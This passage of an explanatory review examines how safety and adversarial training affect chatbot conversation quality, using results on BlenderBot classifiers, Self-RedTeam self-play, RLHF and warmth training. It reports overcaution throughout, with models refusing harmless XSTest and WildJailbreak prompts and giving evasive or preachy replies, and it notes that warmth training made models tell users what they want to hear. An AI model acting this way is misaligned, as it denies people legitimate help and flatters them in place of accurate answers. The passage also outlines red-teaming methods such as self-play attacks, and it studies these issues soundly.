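Developers can also reduce refusals by having the model offer a safe alternative. Cui and colleagues call refusal a false binary because a model can often help without supplying anything dangerous, as in OpenAI's safe-completions. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models no longer refused 263 of them. This suggests that current models could more often offer to explain the topic when they refuse the original request.

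These changes to the dialogue model won't help if a separate classifier blocks the request first. The classifier needs its own harmless examples from the same settings as the attacks, such as the safe messages from hostile conversations in Xu and colleagues' BAD dataset.

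## Does training on attacks make conversation worse?

A model that answers every harmless request can still be worse to talk to than it was before training. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant for three detective novels under 200 pages, with a sentence about each. If the assistant recommends four, it has failed to follow instructions. If one of the novels is 600 pages long, it has made a factual error. It could get all this right but lecture her about violence in fiction, which is a problem of tone. Or it could write three correct, polite sentences so dull that she doesn't want to ask anything else, which makes it less engaging.

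Any of these qualities can get worse while the others stay the same, and researchers measure them in different ways. Niu and Bansal found an improvement in 2018, but they trained their models to understand edited messages, so their result is a poor guide to the effects of training models to refuse requests or avoid subjects.

### Which bot would people rather talk to?

Xu and colleagues compared several protected versions of BlenderBot with the original. People chatted normally with each bot. Crowdworkers then read one conversation from each of two bots and chose the bot they would prefer for a long conversation.

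| Protection | Preferred the protected bot | Preferred the original | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on BAD | 47% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Safety classifier trained without BAD | 45% | 55% | 2.6% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics | 37% | 63% | 8.0% |
| Safety classifier without BAD, plus topic classifier | 50% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned to change the subject | 46% | 54% | 0.0% |
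| Fine-tuned to give a bland reply | 40% | 60% | Not reported |

Only the 37–63 and 40–60 results were statistically significant.

The classifier trained on BAD did not alter BlenderBot itself, and it made the bot change the subject in only 0.3% of its ordinary replies. If a bot replies seven times in a conversation, that affects about one conversation in 50, so the crowdworkers were almost always comparing two conversations written entirely by the same model. The 0.3% rate is better evidence than the 47–53 vote that the classifier did little harm to ordinary chat.

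The bland reply apologised for not knowing what to say and thanked the user for sharing. Xu and colleagues suggest that changing the subject was more engaging because it gave people something new to talk about. This is plausible, but crowdworkers compared each bot only with the original, and the difference between 46% and 40% could easily be due to chance. The bland reply also made up only 1.2% of the bot's replies in a standard set of friendly conversations. Perhaps people noticed even a few such replies, or fine-tuning made the bot's other replies worse too.

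The loss did not appear in the F1 score, an automatic measure of how much the words in a bot's reply overlap with those a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. The original bot scored 0.182, and the version with the bland reply scored 0.189.

The topic classifier learned from Reddit forums about subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, and its training included no attacks. Its poor result therefore shows the effect of avoiding subjects rather than the effect of adversarial data. If the bot changed the subject in 8% of its replies, more than 40% of conversations with seven replies would contain at least one change. But when the researchers added a safety classifier, the result was 50–50, even though the bot changed the subject just as often. Xu and colleagues could not explain this. Chance may partly explain it, since they made 16 comparisons with the original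 BlenderBot.

The choice of underlying model mattered more than any of these protections. Only 23% of crowdworkers preferred unprotected GPT-2 to BlenderBot, and only 24% preferred unprotected DialoGPT to BlenderBot.

All these conversations were ordinary. If a user wanted to discuss an election or a death in the family, the model would probably change the subject more often than the table shows, and the user might mind it more.

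### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally good"

A difference is statistically significant if one that large would rarely occur by chance when people have no real preference. If researchers collect few judgements, they can easily miss a real preference.

Xu and colleagues do not report the number of judgements in each comparison, but their results allow a rough estimate. With a standard test, a 40–60 split becomes significant at about 100 judgements, and a 45–55 split at about 385. Their 40–60 split was significant and their 45–55 split was not, so if every comparison was about the same size, each had between about 100 and 385 judgements.

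Suppose there were 200. The standard error of the 47% result is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times0.53}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs from about 40% to 54%. People might slightly prefer the protected bot, or they might prefer the original by as much as 60 to 40, the same split that counted as a significant loss for the bland reply.

If the true split were 47–53, the researchers would need about 2,200 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who wants to show that two bots are about equally engaging should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. For example, the developer could require the whole interval to lie above 45%. If people really had no preference, about 800 judgements would give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

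### A small model that kept changing the subject

Adding a classifier need not change the dialogue model, but retraining changes the model's replies. Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a small model, with 400 million parameters, that they had trained on Reddit data rewritten to include changes of subject. The rewritten examples came from ordinary Reddit users, so the experiment tested training on safe target replies, not on data from deliberate attacks.

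In friendly conversations, the model's word overlap with people's replies fell from 0.153 to 0.072 because it changed the subject too often. Its perplexity rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have missed most of the damage. The model still gave people's replies nearly the same probability as before, but it often wrote something else.

Fine-tuning only on friendly conversations raised the overlap to 0.187 but made the model unsafe again. The safer mixture, which also included changes of subject, scored 0.186. Two fine-tuned models with offensive material deleted from their training data scored 0.184 and 0.185. The safer mixture had removed the loss in conversational quality, at least by this crude measure.

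### What self-play did to ordinary answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, affected answers to ordinary requests. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The score is the tested model's win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. In IFEval, a program checks whether the model followed instructions such as a length limit or a list of required words. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

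These are the scores for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in per cent:

| Training | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: IFEval | Qwen: MMLU | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: IFEval | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 24.7 | 77.3 | 68.0 |
| Fixed prompts | 22.5 | 68.5 | 78.9 | 21.9 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
| Self-play | 21.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 17.7 | 54.7 | 68.1 |
| Self-play without the reasoning template | 37.7 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 23.3 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
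| Fixed prompts and ordinary examples | 35.5 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 22.6 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 38.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 21.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Qwen's AlpacaEval score fell by about 14 points after training on fixed prompts and 16 after self-play, while its MMLU score did not change. The model evidently kept its knowledge but wrote worse answers.

When the model played the same game without the template for private reasoning, its AlpacaEval score stayed at 37.7, so attack data alone cannot explain the fall. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 33.4 to 20.7 after self-play with the template, but only to 31.7 without it.

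Leaving out the template only partly solved the problem. The Llama model trained this way refused almost half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks, yet its AlpacaEval score fell by less than 1.5 points. AlpacaEval contains mostly everyday requests, so a model can score well on it and still refuse many harmless requests that look suspicious.

**Ordinary examples restored most of Qwen's lost quality.** Half of the 30,000 requests were harmless ones from WildJailbreak, and half came from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The original model wrote both the answers and reasoning that could have led to them, so training on them could not add new knowledge. It probably restored the model's ability to answer ordinary requests and trained it to do so with the template. The researchers did not train a version with ordinary examples but no template, so it is unclear how much each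 effect mattered.

Liu and colleagues' full method lowered IFEval scores for all three Qwen models, from 63.4% to 54.9% for the smallest and from 80.4% to 74.3% for the largest. These results contradict their conclusion, based on AlpacaEval, that the models maintained or improved their ability to follow instructions. AlpacaEval's judge may rate an answer highly even if it is slightly too long or leaves out a required word, while IFEval's program counts it as a failure. The IFEval result matters more for users who need answers in an exact format.

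Even with the ordinary examples, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7 to 21.4, and the score of the version that had lost its refusals fell from 19.7 to 16.3. So the same data did not work equally well for every model.

Small differences in these scores mean little because the scores vary between comparisons in the same paper. In another comparison, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0 on AlpacaEval instead of 33.4, and the version trained with self-play alone scored 14.9 instead of 20.7. Qwen2.5-14B's rise from 36.9 to 38.1 is therefore not evidence that self-play improved its conversation, but the fall of nearly 16 points without ordinary examples is too large to dismiss.

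Latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activity, lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score to 9.7. The same model refused nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and refusing everyday requests may account for much of the fall. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 3 points after the same training, although it refused 45% of XSTest's questions.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Judging by MMLU scores, safety training seems to leave knowledge intact, but other studies have found losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such losses a "safety tax". It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made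 the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report a more encouraging result. They trained models of different sizes on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested their knowledge, reasoning and reading. The small models got worse, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and about as well on tests with them. They warn that experiments on small models alone could therefore mislead researchers.

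Training on attacks may still have harmed the large models. They were compared with language models that had been trained neither to be helpful nor to resist attacks, so the helpfulness training may have hidden a loss caused by the attack training.

The type of test probably matters too. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to choose an answer, while a mathematics problem may require many correct steps. Rahman and colleagues' safety data, for example, made Qwen worse at school mathematics. A developer would need to use both kinds of test.

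### Evasive, preachy or too warm

Bai and colleagues also found that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, for example, the model would recommend therapy or other professional help. Such a reply is not a refusal, and some judge models would classify it as compliance, but people would soon find it tiresome.

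The researchers traced this to how they had collected their data. As in the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues described, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. This helped the researchers explore how badly the model could behave. But the conversations got steadily worse, so after the first turn they contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and the reward model mostly learned what the assistant should not write.

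A flat refusal scored well under this reward model and was easier to learn than being helpful, so reinforcement learning pushed harmlessness too far before the model had become very helpful. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during training. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst, so models could learn to explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it.

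Developers might try to correct a cold or preachy tone by training the model to be warmer, but this can make its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models on replies rewritten to add empathy, reassurance and an informal style. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to stay the same, yet the trained models became less reliable and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The study did not involve attacks, so it doesn't show how safety training affects tone.

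There is less evidence about long-winded replies and long conversations. AlpacaEval corrects its score for length, which makes it a poor measure of whether a model has become wordier, and its requests are single messages. *MTSA*, which trained models on multi-turn attacks, found almost no change on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality that includes follow-up questions. But each MT-Bench conversation has only two user messages, so the test could miss a model that becomes tedious or suspicious after ten messages.

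### The case that the trade-off is inherent

Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same question about how vets sedate dogs. Ninety-five are curious or have a nervous pet, and five want to drug a neighbour's dog. If the question is the chatbot's only input, it has to treat all of them alike. A more detailed answer is more useful to the 95, but it may also be more useful to the five. No change to the training data can remove this conflict, because the message does not show which group the sender belongs to.

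An attacker can also infer what they want by combining several permitted, harmless answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that defending against such attackers requires giving up some usefulness. In the bookshop, the assistant could stop a customer from working out the culprit by refusing to describe any characters, but then it could not help anyone choose a novel.

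Bai and colleagues found a similar conflict in their reward models. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons and varied the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to score the wrong reply higher. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons, for instance, may score a refusal above a helpful answer when someone asks for a bread recipe.

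Mixing in comparisons of summaries did not hurt performance either, so the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness wasn't just a result of training one model to do several things.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train agents for safety, helpfulness or both. The safer agents were generally less helpful (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit), and training for both goals together did not avoid this trade-off.

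*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) tested whether choosing better general data would help. The researchers combined one set of safety examples with each of three general datasets, then fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. With every dataset, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability.

### The case that the data is to blame

Bai and colleagues' results also support the opposite view. Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to prefer help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models were better at this and less sensitive to the mixture. The researchers tested that sensitivity with the loss

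$$L=L_{\text{helpful}}+\lambda L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where λ is the weight on harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The larger model was presumably better at recognising which requests were harmful, so the two goals came into conflict less often.

The kind of safety data also matters. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that adding more safety data eventually made the model "over safe" and less helpful. The researchers then sorted the data into openly harmful requests, requests with hidden harm, and requests that mixed risky and legitimate content. They report that their method, which treats these groups differently, made models safer while largely preserving helpfulness.

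*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. In its theoretical analysis, fine-tuning a safe model to improve its abilities involves a trade-off with safety. The more the new inputs overlap with those in the safety data, the more safety the model loses.

### How much of the loss is avoidable?

The argument about identical messages is sound, but it applies only when honest and malicious users ask for the same thing in the same way. It doesn't explain why a model would write worse recipes or exceed a word limit. The fall in Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval score is therefore a poor example of an inherent trade-off, especially since changing the training restored the score.

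A correlation across trained models doesn't prove that safety must reduce helpfulness either. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 for safety and 70, 60 and 50 for helpfulness. Their scores fall on a straight line, but a different training method might produce a model that scores 75 for both. The researchers who found the 77% relationship say it could reflect a limitation of their training method, too little data or a fundamental conflict.

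The results with three general datasets in the orthogonal-subspace study are stronger evidence against an easy remedy, because they show that adding ordinary conversations may not be enough. But none of the three datasets was built to match the safety examples. Xue and colleagues got much better results from a small set of harmless requests that closely resembled their harmful ones than from a far larger general dataset. The method proposed in the orthogonal-subspace study is meant to keep safety changes separate from the parts of the model that support other abilities, which would make little sense if none of the loss in those abilities could be avoided.

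Data that improves conversation can still make a model less safe. The ordinary examples that restored Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval score after self-play also made the model less resistant to WildJailbreak's attacks.

However, changing the training method can improve the tradeoff between safety and conversation quality. With the same ordinary examples, self-play protected Qwen2.5-14B against WildJailbreak's attacks better than training on fixed prompts did, and the model's AlpacaEval score was no worse. The two smaller Qwen models and Llama also became safer on that test. Their AlpacaEval scores were 0.6 to 1.2 points lower than with fixed prompts, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated tests.
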